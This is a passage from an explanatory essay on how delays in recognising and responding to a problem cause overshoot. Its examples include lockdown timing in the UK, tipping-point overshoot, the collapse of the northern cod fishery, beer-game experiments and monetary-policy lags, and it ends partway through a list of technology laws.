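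The formula assumes that *p* and *U* stay constant. A weed spreads more slowly as it fills the lake, so the dredger may again be able to clear it faster than it grows, but only after most of the damage is done. If the response weakens during the delay, as Collingridge feared, it has to start earlier to succeed.

### Britain in March 2020

By 12 March 2020, the United Kingdom had reported 590 cases of COVID-19 and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people had struggled to grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. From 13 March, the government asked anyone with symptoms to stay at home. On 16 March it advised everyone to keep their distance from others, on 20 March it closed pubs and restaurants, and on 23 March it announced a mandatory lockdown.

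For much of this time, its scientific advisers believed that infections doubled every five or six days. Notes of a ministerial meeting on 20 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, record Whitty's estimate as four to five days. He also expected to wait two to three weeks for evidence that any measure was working. Even on his figures, infections could double roughly three to five times before that evidence arrived.

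Cases were growing faster than the advisers had estimated. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, compared case counts across Europe and found that they had doubled every three days on average before governments intervened. At that rate, cases rise 25-fold in two weeks, compared with sixfold under the advisers' estimate. The team and a public health team both presented the three-day figure to the government's modelling group on 20 March, and the advisers soon revised their estimate.

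Pellis and colleagues also found that a new measure took at least nine days to show up in the case counts, and cases could grow eightfold in that time. Britain was mostly testing hospital patients, so an infection entered the count only after the person had fallen ill, worsened enough to need hospital care and received a test result. The team estimated the British growth rate at about 0.24 a day, which makes *p*τ about 2.2. This is well above the limit of 1 for proportional correction and slightly above Middleton and Miller's limit of 2.

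On 23 March, Pellis and colleagues told the modelling group about the nine-day delay. Their analysis implied that the government had to decide on a lockdown before it could see whether closing the pubs had worked. They also calculated that doubling the number of hospital beds would gain only three days.

Despite these limits, the lockdown brought infections down. It was a single drastic step rather than a response in proportion to the latest count, and it also worked differently from the dredger. A contact-tracing team has a fixed capacity, and a large enough epidemic overwhelms it. A lockdown lowers *p* itself by reducing the number of people each patient infects. If *p* becomes negative, the epidemic shrinks whatever its size.

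For the same reason, steady feedback can work better in an epidemic than the linear equation suggests. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (2023) simulated restrictions that tightened and loosened automatically as cases rose and fell. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 per cent, with slightly lighter restrictions on average. The longer delay forced the controller to respond more gently.

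A late lockdown could therefore still succeed, but more people would die first. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published with its 2025 report on political decisions, concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and estimates that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

That number comes from a model by Knock and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave as it happened, 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier and 132,800 with one a week later. The model's range for the earlier lockdown is 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so acting a week sooner could have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

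The report's executive summary claimed that modelling "has established" the reduction. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this overstated the certainty of the result. The regulator also learned from Neil Ferguson, who had given the Inquiry evidence based on the model, that the simulation had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 therefore cannot be the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

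The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too strong. He added, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the main report had used more careful wording and that its conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence. The regulator had not disputed that conclusion. *The Covid Inquiry’s Modelling Problem* objects more broadly that no model can recreate what people would have done, since many were keeping their distance before the law required it.

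A second model gives a larger effect in the same direction. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), introducing all the measures one week earlier reduces confirmed cases by 74 per cent and deaths by about 34,000, and introducing them two weeks earlier reduces cases by 93 per cent. Each week therefore divides the number of cases by nearly four, which is consistent with steady doubling about every three and a half days. The two models' estimates of lives saved differ considerably, and both depend on assumptions about behaviour. The conclusion that a week mattered a great deal is much safer, because it follows from the doubling time alone.

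The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* also describes something that resembles a latest start, saying that by the time the governments of the UK first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one. It suggests that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The second model supports the claim that it might have been shorter, since lockdown lasts 35 days instead of 69 if all the measures come a week earlier. Neither model shows that Britain could have avoided a lockdown, because both include one in every scenario with earlier measures.

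## Overshoot that can be undone and overshoot that cannot

The word "overshoot" covers three different situations. Suppose swimmers can tolerate up to two hectares of weed on the lake from the previous section. If the weed covers three hectares, it has exceeded that limit, but the dredger can still clear it. At 16 hectares, it reaches the threshold beyond which the dredger cannot keep up. If the dredger rusts beyond use while the council debates paying for it, the town has lost its means of recovery, even if the weed still covers only three hectares.

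A society can exceed a limit for a long time and still return within it. It can also lose the means of recovery before it exceeds any limit.

### Oscillation or collapse

Hutchinson's herd swung around the land's *carrying capacity*, the number of animals the land could feed. That number stayed the same however many animals grazed. Real grazing land can wear out, which changes the result even if the delay and the response stay the same.

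Suppose a pasture can feed 1,000 goats, and its owners want exactly that many. Each year they change the size of the herd by half the gap they saw a year earlier. If they start with 400 goats, they will have 1,150 by year three. In the table, "slow erosion" means that for every ten goats too many, the pasture permanently loses room for two goats a year. With "fast erosion" it loses room for five. The number in brackets is how many goats the pasture can still feed.

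| Year | No erosion | Slow erosion | Fast erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,150 (1,000) | 1,150 (1,000) | 1,150 (1,000) |
| 6 | 1,000 (1,000) | 985 (906) | 963 (681) |
| 9 | 981 (1,000) | 863 (885) | 545 (248) |
| 11 | 1,009 (1,000) | 879 (885) | 249 (0) |

With no erosion, the herd swings a little and settles at 1,000. With slow erosion it also settles, but at about 885. With fast erosion the owners sell goats every year from year five onwards, and it doesn't help, because the pasture shrinks as quickly as the herd does. The herd stays nearly 300 goats too large until nothing is left to eat. (Grass that grew back would soften this result.)

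*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made the distinction famous. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and they used it to test whether growth would level off smoothly, overshoot and oscillate, or overshoot and collapse. They concluded that without a change of course, growth would end in collapse during the twenty-first century, because a world above its limits uses up resources and damages land that it will need later.

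*Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) names three conditions that together produce overshoot: rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or error in responding to that limit. The original 1972 book counts social delays as well as physical ones, because institutions "almost never change in anticipation of a social need".

It also describes how people weaken the signals that would otherwise slow them down. As blue whales became scarce, whalers bought bigger and more powerful boats, and when that was no longer enough, they moved on to fin whales and then sei whales. Each step kept the industry going and left fewer whales to recover.

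The economist Robert Solow, among others, objected that the model had no price system. When copper becomes scarce its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and switch to other materials. This is balancing feedback, and it can start well before the copper runs out. The model is also very coarse, with a single resource, a single class of pollutant and no national borders. The modellers acknowledged this and claimed to show only the broad pattern of behaviour.

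Defenders reply that errors in estimating the limits matter little when growth is exponential (*Evaluating ‘overshoot and collapse’ futures*, 2010). If resource use doubles every 20 years, for example, doubling the planet's resources delays the limits by only about 20 years. This is correct as long as growth stays exponential, but Solow objects that scarcity changes the growth rate.

*The Limits to Growth* said in 1972 that the fifth, sixth and perhaps seventh billion people might arrive before 2000. The sixth billion arrived just before then, but population growth slowed as birth rates fell, and the seventh took until about 2011.

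*The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) compared later data with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. The data were closest to two scenarios, one that assumes larger resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one that assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Herrington considers the model "still prescient", and her summary was published by the Club of Rome, which had commissioned the original study. But the scenarios had barely diverged by the time her data ended. The good fit is evidence that the model describes growth well, but the dispute is about what happens after growth stops.

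### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Some parts of the climate, which climate scientists call *tipping elements*, may have thresholds of their own. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents, carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water sinks less readily, and the circulation weakens further. Beyond some level of warming, this reinforcing feedback could shut the circulation down.

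It is natural to think of the threshold as the point of no return. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, argue that the point of no return may lie well beyond it, since a slow system needs time to tip. They simulated the AMOC with a threshold at 4°C of warming and compared two paths that both end at 1.5°C:

- On one path, warming peaks 1°C above the threshold and takes about 3,500 years to settle. The flow drops from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second and does not recover.
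- On the other, warming peaks 2°C above the threshold but settles within 1,150 years. The flow weakens sharply and then recovers.

In the model, the Amazon rainforest can survive above its warming threshold for only years or decades, much less time than a polar ice cap, because land that loses trees becomes hotter, which kills more trees. When warming peaked at 5°C and settled at 1.5°C after 120 years, the forest died back, but an ice cap with a threshold of only 2°C survived. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle, the ice cap disappeared, but the forest was unharmed because warming never reached its threshold.

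The rule behind these results comes from Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. Near a threshold of this type, the state *x* of the system approximately follows, in suitable units,

*x*′(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *x*(*t*)²

Here *r* is how far the warming is above the threshold. While *r* is negative, the system has a resting point at *x* = −√(−*r*). When *r* becomes positive, the resting point vanishes and *x* starts to climb, slowly at first.

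Suppose the warming rises to a peak of *R* above the threshold and then falls, so that *r* = *R* − *c*·*t*². The border between recovery and collapse is the path *x* = √*c*·*t*. Along this path, *r* + *x*² equals *R* and the slope is √*c*, so it solves the equation only when *R* = √*c*. The warming stays above the threshold for a time *t*ₑ = 2√(*R*/*c*). Eliminating *c* gives *R*·*t*ₑ² = 4 at the border, and the system recovers if the product is smaller.

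The 2021 paper puts this into measurable terms. Let *D* be the distance from the threshold down to the level where warming finally settles, and let *s* be the time the system needs to recover from a small disturbance at that level. The overshoot is safe if

*R*/*D* < 16·(*s*/*t*ₑ)²

If the peak is as far above the threshold as the final level is below it, the system can safely stay above the threshold for up to four times its own recovery time. Staying there safely for twice as long requires a peak only a quarter as far above the threshold. Doubling the peak's height above the threshold shortens the safe time by only about 30 per cent.

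The models are deliberately simple, and most have a single timescale. Ritchie and colleagues took the thresholds from earlier estimates and treated each element separately. They also noted that warming may not be reversible as fast as some of their safe paths require. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, one of the team, said the result means there is always value in trying to slow and reverse warming, while the sustainability scientist Steven Lade worried that people could misread it as permission to wait a century or more.

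Later work has mostly narrowed the safe range. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, found that the rule overestimates the safe time for large overshoots. When *R* is well above *D*, doubling the peak can halve the safe time. The AMOC path that recovered is just inside the range where the original rule works, with a peak 2°C above the threshold and a final level 2.5°C below it.

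One tipping element can also push another over its threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) examines a slow element that acts on a faster one, using simple models that pair the AMOC with the Amazon and the Greenland ice sheet with the AMOC. The faster element can briefly cross its threshold and still return. In the paper's introductory example, a weak link caused no overshoot, a stronger one caused a safe overshoot, and an even stronger one caused collapse.

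A short overshoot is usually safer than a long one of the same height, but not always, because the speed of the change can also matter. In *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (2025), faster forcing can keep the circulation from collapsing, because salt from further south makes up the loss in time. But the review *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) cites another simple AMOC model in which some fast overshoots are more dangerous than slower ones.

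The review also shows how uncertain the inputs are. It puts the AMOC threshold between 1.4 and 8°C. Its best estimate of how long a collapse takes is 50 years, with a range of 15 to 300, whereas the 2021 paper assumed centuries. If the shorter figures are right, the AMOC would tolerate much less overshoot than the earlier simulation suggests. Warm-water coral reefs have almost no margin, with an estimated threshold of 1.2°C and a timescale of about ten years.

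For a peak of 2°C, the review estimates that returning to 1.5°C within 100 years would leave three elements about as likely as not to tip, instead of five. This estimate needs some caution because the review assesses the risk with the inverse-square rule but reverses the rule in its worked example, where doubling the peak cuts the allowed time to a quarter.

Norman Steinert, who led the review with Ritchie and Nico Wunderling, told CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, that shortening an overshoot is arguably even more important than lowering its peak. He added that the two are linked, because a higher peak takes longer to reverse.

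### When the power to correct decays

In all of these climate models, people can still lower the temperature when they decide to. In *Beyond the Limits*, their 1992 sequel, Meadows, Meadows and Randers worried about a worse case, in which the problems caused by overshoot overwhelm people's capacity to respond. For example, a government that must spend its budget on disaster relief has less left for preventing the next disaster.

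The lake example can include this. The weed again starts at *x*₀ = 1 hectare and doubles every year, but now the dredger rusts. Its capacity falls from *U*₀ hectares a year at a steady rate δ, both before and after it starts work:

*U*(*t*) = *U*₀·*e*^(−δ*t*)

Once the dredger is working, the weed follows *x*′ = *p*·*x* − *U*. It is easier to follow the ratio *z* = *x*/*U*, the amount of weed for each unit of dredging capacity. Since the weed grows at rate *p* while the capacity shrinks at rate δ, the ratio follows

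*z*′ = (*p* + δ)·*z* − 1

The dredger wins only if *z* is below 1/(*p* + δ) when it starts. After a delay of τ years, *z* has grown to (*x*₀/*U*₀)·*e*^((*p*+δ)τ), so recovery requires

*x*₀·*e*^((*p*+δ)τ) < *U*₀/(*p* + δ)

Without decay, this is the latest-start formula from the previous section. Decay makes the requirement harder to meet, because the problem grows faster relative to the response and the response must start stronger to allow for its continued weakening.

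With *U*₀/*p* = 16 hectares, as before, the latest start changes as follows:

| Dredging capacity | δ | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 0 | 4 years |
| halves every 4 years | *p*/4 | 2.9 years |
| halves every 2 years | *p*/2 | 2.3 years |
| halves every year | *p* | 1.5 years |

A stronger response also gives less extra time to act. If the dredgers lose half their capacity every two years, adding a second one postpones the latest possible start by only eight months, instead of a year.

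A response that starts slightly too late can appear to work for more than a year. Suppose dredging capacity halves every two years and the dredger starts after 2.4 years, about six weeks past the deadline. The weed shrinks from 5.3 hectares to 4.5 over the next 15 months. Then the dredger can no longer keep up with the weed's growth, and three years after dredging began, the weed covers 6.7 hectares.

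These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, because they depend on the chosen rates and a real response may stop weakening or be rebuilt, as when the town repairs the dredger. The formula matters for gradual disempowerment, where people's influence is itself the correcting force, but it is no basis for expecting any particular value of δ.

### The northern cod

The northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador, are the best-known case of a fishery whose managers acted late. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, mostly on foreign trawlers, and then fell steeply. *The Limits to Growth* listed Atlantic cod among the species becoming scarce. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, and its own fleet expanded.

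By the mid-1980s, fishermen in small boats near the shore were complaining that they caught fewer and smaller cod, but government scientists thought the stock was growing. The scientists relied partly on catch rates from offshore trawlers. Better equipment hid the decline, as it had in whaling, because catch rates stay high as long as trawlers can find the remaining shoals.

In 1989 the scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock, and their advice implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes. The government allowed 235,000, largely to protect jobs. On 2 July 1992 it closed the fishery, after the stock had fallen to at most a few per cent of its former size. About 30,000 people lost their jobs.

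The government expected the closure to last two years. It lasted 32, although the government allowed small inshore fisheries at times. The stock stayed very low for about two decades before it began a partial recovery. In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, after scientists revised the threshold below which they consider the stock critically depleted. The stock was still far below its size in the 1960s.

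The fleets had clearly exceeded a limit, since they caught more cod than the stock could replace. It is less certain whether they also pushed the stock past a threshold. A small stock may struggle to regrow, because few adults spawn and seals can eat a large share of them. But cold water and a collapse of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, may also explain the slow recovery, and some fishing continued. The moratorium was close to the strongest response available to a government, but it could only stop the catch, and by 1992 very few fish were left to rebuild the stock.

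## Experiments on how people manage delayed systems

The scientists who overestimated the northern cod stock had misleading data, but in laboratory experiments people mishandle delays even when they have most of the information they need. The best-known of these experiments uses a board game about beer distribution.

### The beer game

Teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the Beer Distribution Game to introduce management students to feedback and delay. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), Sterman used the game as an experiment. He published the final version of the paper in 1989.

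Four players form a supply chain. Customers buy from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week every player does the same things:

1. Take in any beer that has arrived.
2. Fill the incoming order as far as stock allows, and carry the rest over as a backlog.
3. Record the stock or backlog.
4. Decide how much to order.

Orders and shipments both take time, so a player waits at least three weeks for new beer, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case of backlog costs a dollar. Every player puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

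At the start, everyone holds 12 cases and orders four a week. From week 5 until the end, customers buy exactly eight cases a week.

Over four years, Sterman collected results from 48 games played by MIT students and business executives. He discarded the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the remaining results slightly overstate how well people played. The table gives averages for each position.

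| Player | Highest weekly order | Worst backlog | Largest stock | Cost compared with benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 cases | 25 cases | 20 cases | 8 times |
| Wholesaler | 19 cases | 46 cases | 41 cases | 13 times |
| Distributor | 27 cases | 45 cases | 49 cases | 12 times |
| Factory | 32 cases | 23 cases | 50 cases | 7 times |

Customers raised their orders by four cases, and the increase had grown to 28 cases by the time it reached the factory. Stocks ran out one after another along the chain, so players ordered more. Then the beer arrived, stocks piled up, and orders collapsed. A full swing took 21 weeks on average. Sterman stopped each game after about 36 weeks, so we can't tell whether the swings would have died out.

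The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. To find the benchmark, Sterman took a simple ordering rule that used only the information players had, and searched by computer for the settings that cost least. The true optimum was too complicated to calculate and might cost even less.

### Forgetting what is already on the way

Sterman compares the players' mistake to that of a restaurant customer who, still hungry, orders another meal every time the waiter passes and ends up with a table full of dinners.

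To measure this, he fitted a rule to each player's orders. In simplified notation, it is

*order* = *L* + *a*·(*S* − *stock* − *b*·*pipeline*)

Here *L* is the demand the player expects, *S* is a target, and *pipeline* is the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. A backlog counts as negative stock, and orders can't fall below zero. The number *a* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, so it corresponds to the response strength *k*. The number *b* is the share of the pipeline that the player takes into account, from 0 if they ignore orders until they arrive to 1 if they count every case on order.

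The rule accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in orders. The average *b* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the pipeline.

Suppose a shop is 12 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. Each week, the manager orders enough to cover normal sales plus whatever still seems to be missing.

| Share of pipeline counted | Extra orders in the first three weeks | Result |
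|---|---|---|
| All | 12, 0, 0 | the gap closes exactly |
| A third | 12, 8, 5 | 13 cases too many |
| None | 12, 12, 12 | 24 cases too many |

Two of Sterman's factories illustrate the extremes. One ignored its pipeline completely and tried to close 65 per cent of the gap every week. When its distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, it raised its own from 4 to 50 and ended up with 69 cases in stock. The other factory counted its whole pipeline and tried to close 35 per cent of the gap each week. Its distributor's orders were even more erratic, reaching 50 cases, but the factory's own orders rose by less.

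In the best settings Sterman found, both *a* and *b* equal 1, so the player tries to close the whole gap every week. This is safe because the player subtracts what is already on the way, but such a strong response would have been dangerous for the taxi board. The limits on *k*τ apply to someone who reacts only to an old reading and doesn't allow for their own recent actions.

A player who forgets the orders already in the pipeline will order too much even with a perfect forecast of demand. Few players saw this, and most thought they needed better forecasts. When Sterman asked them after the game to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell. Some refused to believe the true figures.

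Sterman's players did not know what customers would order, which might explain some of their panic. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational reasons for orders to swing. Orders still varied more at each step away from the customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

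### Fires and hidden delays

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied a harder problem than the beer game, using a computer game in which the player is a fire chief who sends units across a map of forest. The fire grows while the player hesitates, whereas the weekly demand for beer stays the same however badly the players order.

In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder summarise Brehmer's earlier results. Players coped fairly well with the time that units needed to travel and put out a fire, and quickly learned to respond fast and with many units. They had much more trouble when units started late after an order, or when reports from the units arrived late. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that players can watch a unit crossing the map but have to infer the other two delays. If so, a short hidden delay may do more harm than a longer visible one.

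They then tested whether players understood the travel delay. Ten students fought 28 simulated fires with eight units. Some fires started close to the base, where one unit was enough. Others started further away and needed four, because they would spread while the units were travelling. Players sent an average of 4.2 units to the distant fires, which was about right, but they sent 3.2 to the close ones. They lost 5.7 squares of forest to each distant fire, but would have lost four if they had left the units at the base and then sent them to the right places.

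Sending more units than necessary to a small fire isn't obviously a mistake. Using extra units carried no penalty in this experiment, and the only reason to hold some back was that a second fire occasionally broke out. When a problem grows by itself, a response that is too large may also do much less harm than one that is too small.

The players had also got around the delay by moving nearly all their units from the base into the forest before any fire started. In a second experiment, with 40 students, Brehmer and Nählinder did not allow this. Players who could not move units early failed to distinguish between fires that needed different numbers of units, and they performed worse than players who could move them early. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that players moved their units early to avoid having to learn the delay. In *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*,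 Bakken (1989) reports a related finding from Brehmer's work, that the best players planned ahead instead of reacting to the fire they could see.

Sterman and Diehl's *Effects of feedback complexity on dynamic decision making* (1993; final version published in 1995) varied the delay separately from the strength of feedback, meaning how strongly players' decisions change the conditions they face next. Players performed worse as either one increased.

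### Mistaking a stock for its flow

Even without delay or feedback, many people misjudge how a stock responds to its flows. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. About 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

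No calculation is necessary. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross. The most common wrong answer was the moment when it was filling fastest.

Cronin and colleagues then tried to make the task easier.

| Version | Participants | Fullest: correct | Emptiest: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes instead of 30, line graph | 63 MIT students | 52% | 41% |
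| The same, bar graph | 64 MIT students | 69% | 55% |
| The same, table of numbers | 78 MIT students | 54% | 45% |
| The same, written out in sentences | 59 MIT students | 47% | 42% |
| 30 minutes, water in a bathtub | 13 Carnegie Mellon students | 23% | 31% |
| 30 minutes, distance between two cars | 16 Carnegie Mellon students | 38% | 31% |
| 30 minutes, right answers let people leave early | 32 George Mason students | 16% | 13% |

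They conclude that none of these changes solves the problem, and that many people do not understand accumulation. However, the groups with the bathtub and the cars were too small to rule out a moderate improvement, and the bar graph may have helped a little.

Cronin and colleagues told 37 students that a store starts empty and that ten people enter and five leave every minute, then asked how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Almost half got it wrong, mostly by answering five every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

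The *correlation heuristic* is the habit of assuming that a stock follows the same pattern as its flow. When 282 MIT students drew the number of people in a store over time, 46 per cent got it wrong, and 71 per cent of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

This habit leads people to overlook a delay. Suppose ten litres a minute run into a bath and five run out. If someone cuts the inflow to seven litres, the bath keeps filling, and the level falls only once the inflow drops below five. Anyone who expects the level to fall as soon as the inflow does will think they can safely wait until the bath is nearly full before turning down the tap.

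Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007) found the same error about climate change, again among MIT graduate students. At the time, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. Most participants thought that concentrations in the air could level off while emissions still exceeded removal. Someone who believes this may see little risk in waiting for clear evidence of harm, because they would expect a cut in emissions to bring quick relief. But the experiment doesn't establish that the error makes people favour waiting. They might also prefer to wait because they dislike the cost of cutting emissions or doubt the forecasts.

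### What helps, and whether institutions do better

Croson and Donohue found that letting players see each other's stocks made orders steadier at the upstream end of the supply chain. A player running the factory who sees the retailer's stock building up can stop brewing before incoming orders collapse.

Cronin and colleagues describe learning in such tasks as often slow and weak, even with repeated attempts and rewards. Fu and Gonzalez, however, found that performance in the beer game improved significantly as people replayed it. In the department store task, George Mason students who were told only whether their answers were right also improved, from about 15 per cent correct on the first attempt to over 80 per cent on the sixth, although some may have found the right answers by elimination. Participants in both cases could repeat the same task within a short time, which governments can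 rarely do with a crisis.

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that graphs with two axes may hide what people understand. Cronin and colleagues tried versions of the task with tables and text, and their results count against this explanation but don't settle it, because people may still need the question worded differently to show what they understand. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of displaying results in a more complicated task. Participants knew what made the task difficult but couldn't cope with it well with either display.

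Unlike these players, a public agency can employ specialists, keep records, run models and take months over a decision. The beer game forbids players to talk to each other. Some players were experienced executives, but they had about 90 minutes to learn the rules and play. Sterman finds it implausible that real managers forget what they have ordered.

Simple tools could also remove much of the error. When Sterman replaced the players with a computer that followed their estimated rules, costs fell by only about 5 per cent, because the rules were applied more consistently but still contained the same mistake. With better settings, the same kind of rule produced costs a tenth as high. An agency would avoid the players' main error if it recorded every measure it had started and subtracted their expected effects from the correction needed before adding another, provided its estimates were reasonably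 good.

Sterman worries that nobody in a real economy can see the whole pipeline. A property developer knows about its own half-built offices but not all those its competitors are planning. If each developer responds sensibly to a shortage, together they may build far too many offices. He notes that markets with long construction times and poor knowledge of rivals' plans, such as commercial property and machine tools, are among the least stable. In American industry from 1947 to 1987, the production of materials also varied around its trend by about 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for consumer goods. This pattern resembles the one in the beer game, but the resemblance doesn't show that the cause is the same.

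Governments can have the same problem when several ministries, regulators and courts respond to one harm. Each may keep perfect records of its own measures and still respond too strongly, because it doesn't know what measures the others have already started.

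## The parts of political delay, from recognition to enforcement

An agency can subtract the expected effects of its earlier measures only if it knows roughly when they will arrive. For political measures, this depends on four successive delays. In the tannery example from the first section, they are:

- the *recognition lag*, from the first pollution until officials accept that the river has a problem
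- the *decision lag*, from then until the legislature adopts restrictions
- the *implementation lag*, from adoption until the tanneries have to comply
- the *effect lag*, from then until the river runs clear

Friedman divided the delay in monetary policy into three parts, which the blog post *The three lags on monetary policy* lists as the time from need to recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Three parts are enough for a central bank because it can carry out a decision almost at once. A law usually needs the fourth part, because years can pass between its adoption and the date its first duty takes effect.

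Economists also distinguish the *inside lag*, the time policymakers need to act, from the *outside lag*, the time the economy needs to respond. Central banks have a short inside lag. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, for example, meets eight times a year. But Cagan and Schwartz warn that a long outside lag can cancel this advantage. In legislatures, by contrast, most of the delay comes before anyone has to change anything.

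### Long and variable lags

Monetary policy is the best-measured case, because central banks record the date of every decision and statisticians regularly publish figures for prices and output. Friedman and Anna Schwartz compared the growth of the money supply with 18 American business cycles. *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015) quotes Friedman's finding that, on average, money growth peaked about 16 months before business did and reached its low point about 12 months before business did. In individual cycles, the lead ranged from 6 to 29 months at peaks and from 4 to 22 months at troughs.

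Critics, including the economist John Culbertson, objected that Friedman had compared the *growth* of money with the *level* of business. In a regular cycle, growth peaks a quarter of a cycle before the level does, or 12 months before in a four-year cycle. Much of the lead Friedman found could therefore result from how he measured it.

Later researchers used other methods and still found long lags for prices, though output responds sooner. The Atlanta Fed's *Can 1970s Help Inform Future Path of Monetary Policy* (2022) cites two studies that put the main effect on inflation about two years after the central bank acts, and a third, for the euro area, that puts it at about 18 months. A Bank of England paper, *The lag from monetary policy actions to inflation* (2002), used British and American data from 1953 to 2001 and found a lag of over a year, which better information and more sophisticated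 financial markets had not shortened much. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) pooled 67 studies and found that prices took 29 months on average to show the full effect.

Some behaviour changes much faster. In Marketplace's *Milton Friedman's long and variable lag, explained* (2023), the economist Carvalho describes research finding that Spanish households cut spending as little as five days after a central bank decision, while employment responded more slowly. He cautions that this is one study of one country. A single decision can thus have several effect lags, and a central bank trying to correct inflation has to plan around the lag for inflation, however quickly households react.

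### Why a variable lag is harder to handle than a long one

Friedman's reasoning about badly timed policy, which the first section mentioned, rests on a short formula. Let *A* be the typical size of the economy's swings without the policy, *B* the typical size of the policy's own effects, and *r* the correlation between the two. If the policy always pushes exactly against the swing, *r* is −1. The size *S* of the combined swings follows from

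*S*² = *A*² + *B*² + 2·*r*·*A*·*B*

The policy makes the economy steadier only if *S* is smaller than *A*, which requires

*r* < −*B*/(2·*A*)

A policy whose effects are uncorrelated with the swings (*r* = 0) always makes them larger. A policy whose effects are as large as the swings reduces them only if the correlation is below −0.5.

Suppose the economy goes through a regular four-year cycle and the government times its measures to cancel it. If the measures take effect *d* months early or late, *r* is −cos(360°·*d*/48). The table shows the size of the remaining swings relative to those with no policy.

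| Effect arrives early or late by | Policy as large as the swings | Policy half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0% | 50% |
| 6 months | 77% | 74% |
| 8 months | 100% | 87% |
| 12 months | 141% | 112% |

A government that knows the cycle and faces a lag of exactly two years can act two years ahead, so this case belongs in the first row. The second row covers a lag that averages one year but is sometimes six months and sometimes eighteen. This lag is shorter on average but leaves much larger swings, because nobody knows in advance how long it will be. With the range Friedman reported at peaks, a measure timed for the average could miss by more than a year. The half-strength policy does better in every row except the first, so uncertainty about timing is a reason for responding more weakly.

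Actual business cycles are irregular, so acting two years ahead requires a good forecast. Cagan and Schwartz conclude that a longer lag therefore makes short-run stabilisation less practicable. Variation in the lag does damage even when the forecast is perfect.

A variable lag also makes it hard to learn from the past. If inflation hasn't moved a year after a rate rise, the rise may have been too small, or its effect may still be on the way. A central bank that knew the lag was 18 months would wait another six. Without that knowledge, it may raise rates again, like the beer game players who ordered twice for the same shortage.

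This is consistent with the earlier result that dead time is the worst pattern of delay for stability. That result concerns a response spread over time in the same way on every occasion, whereas here the whole response arrives early on one occasion and late on the next.

### Five technology laws

For laws, it is possible to date most of the steps. The table covers five:

- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data
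- the EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is
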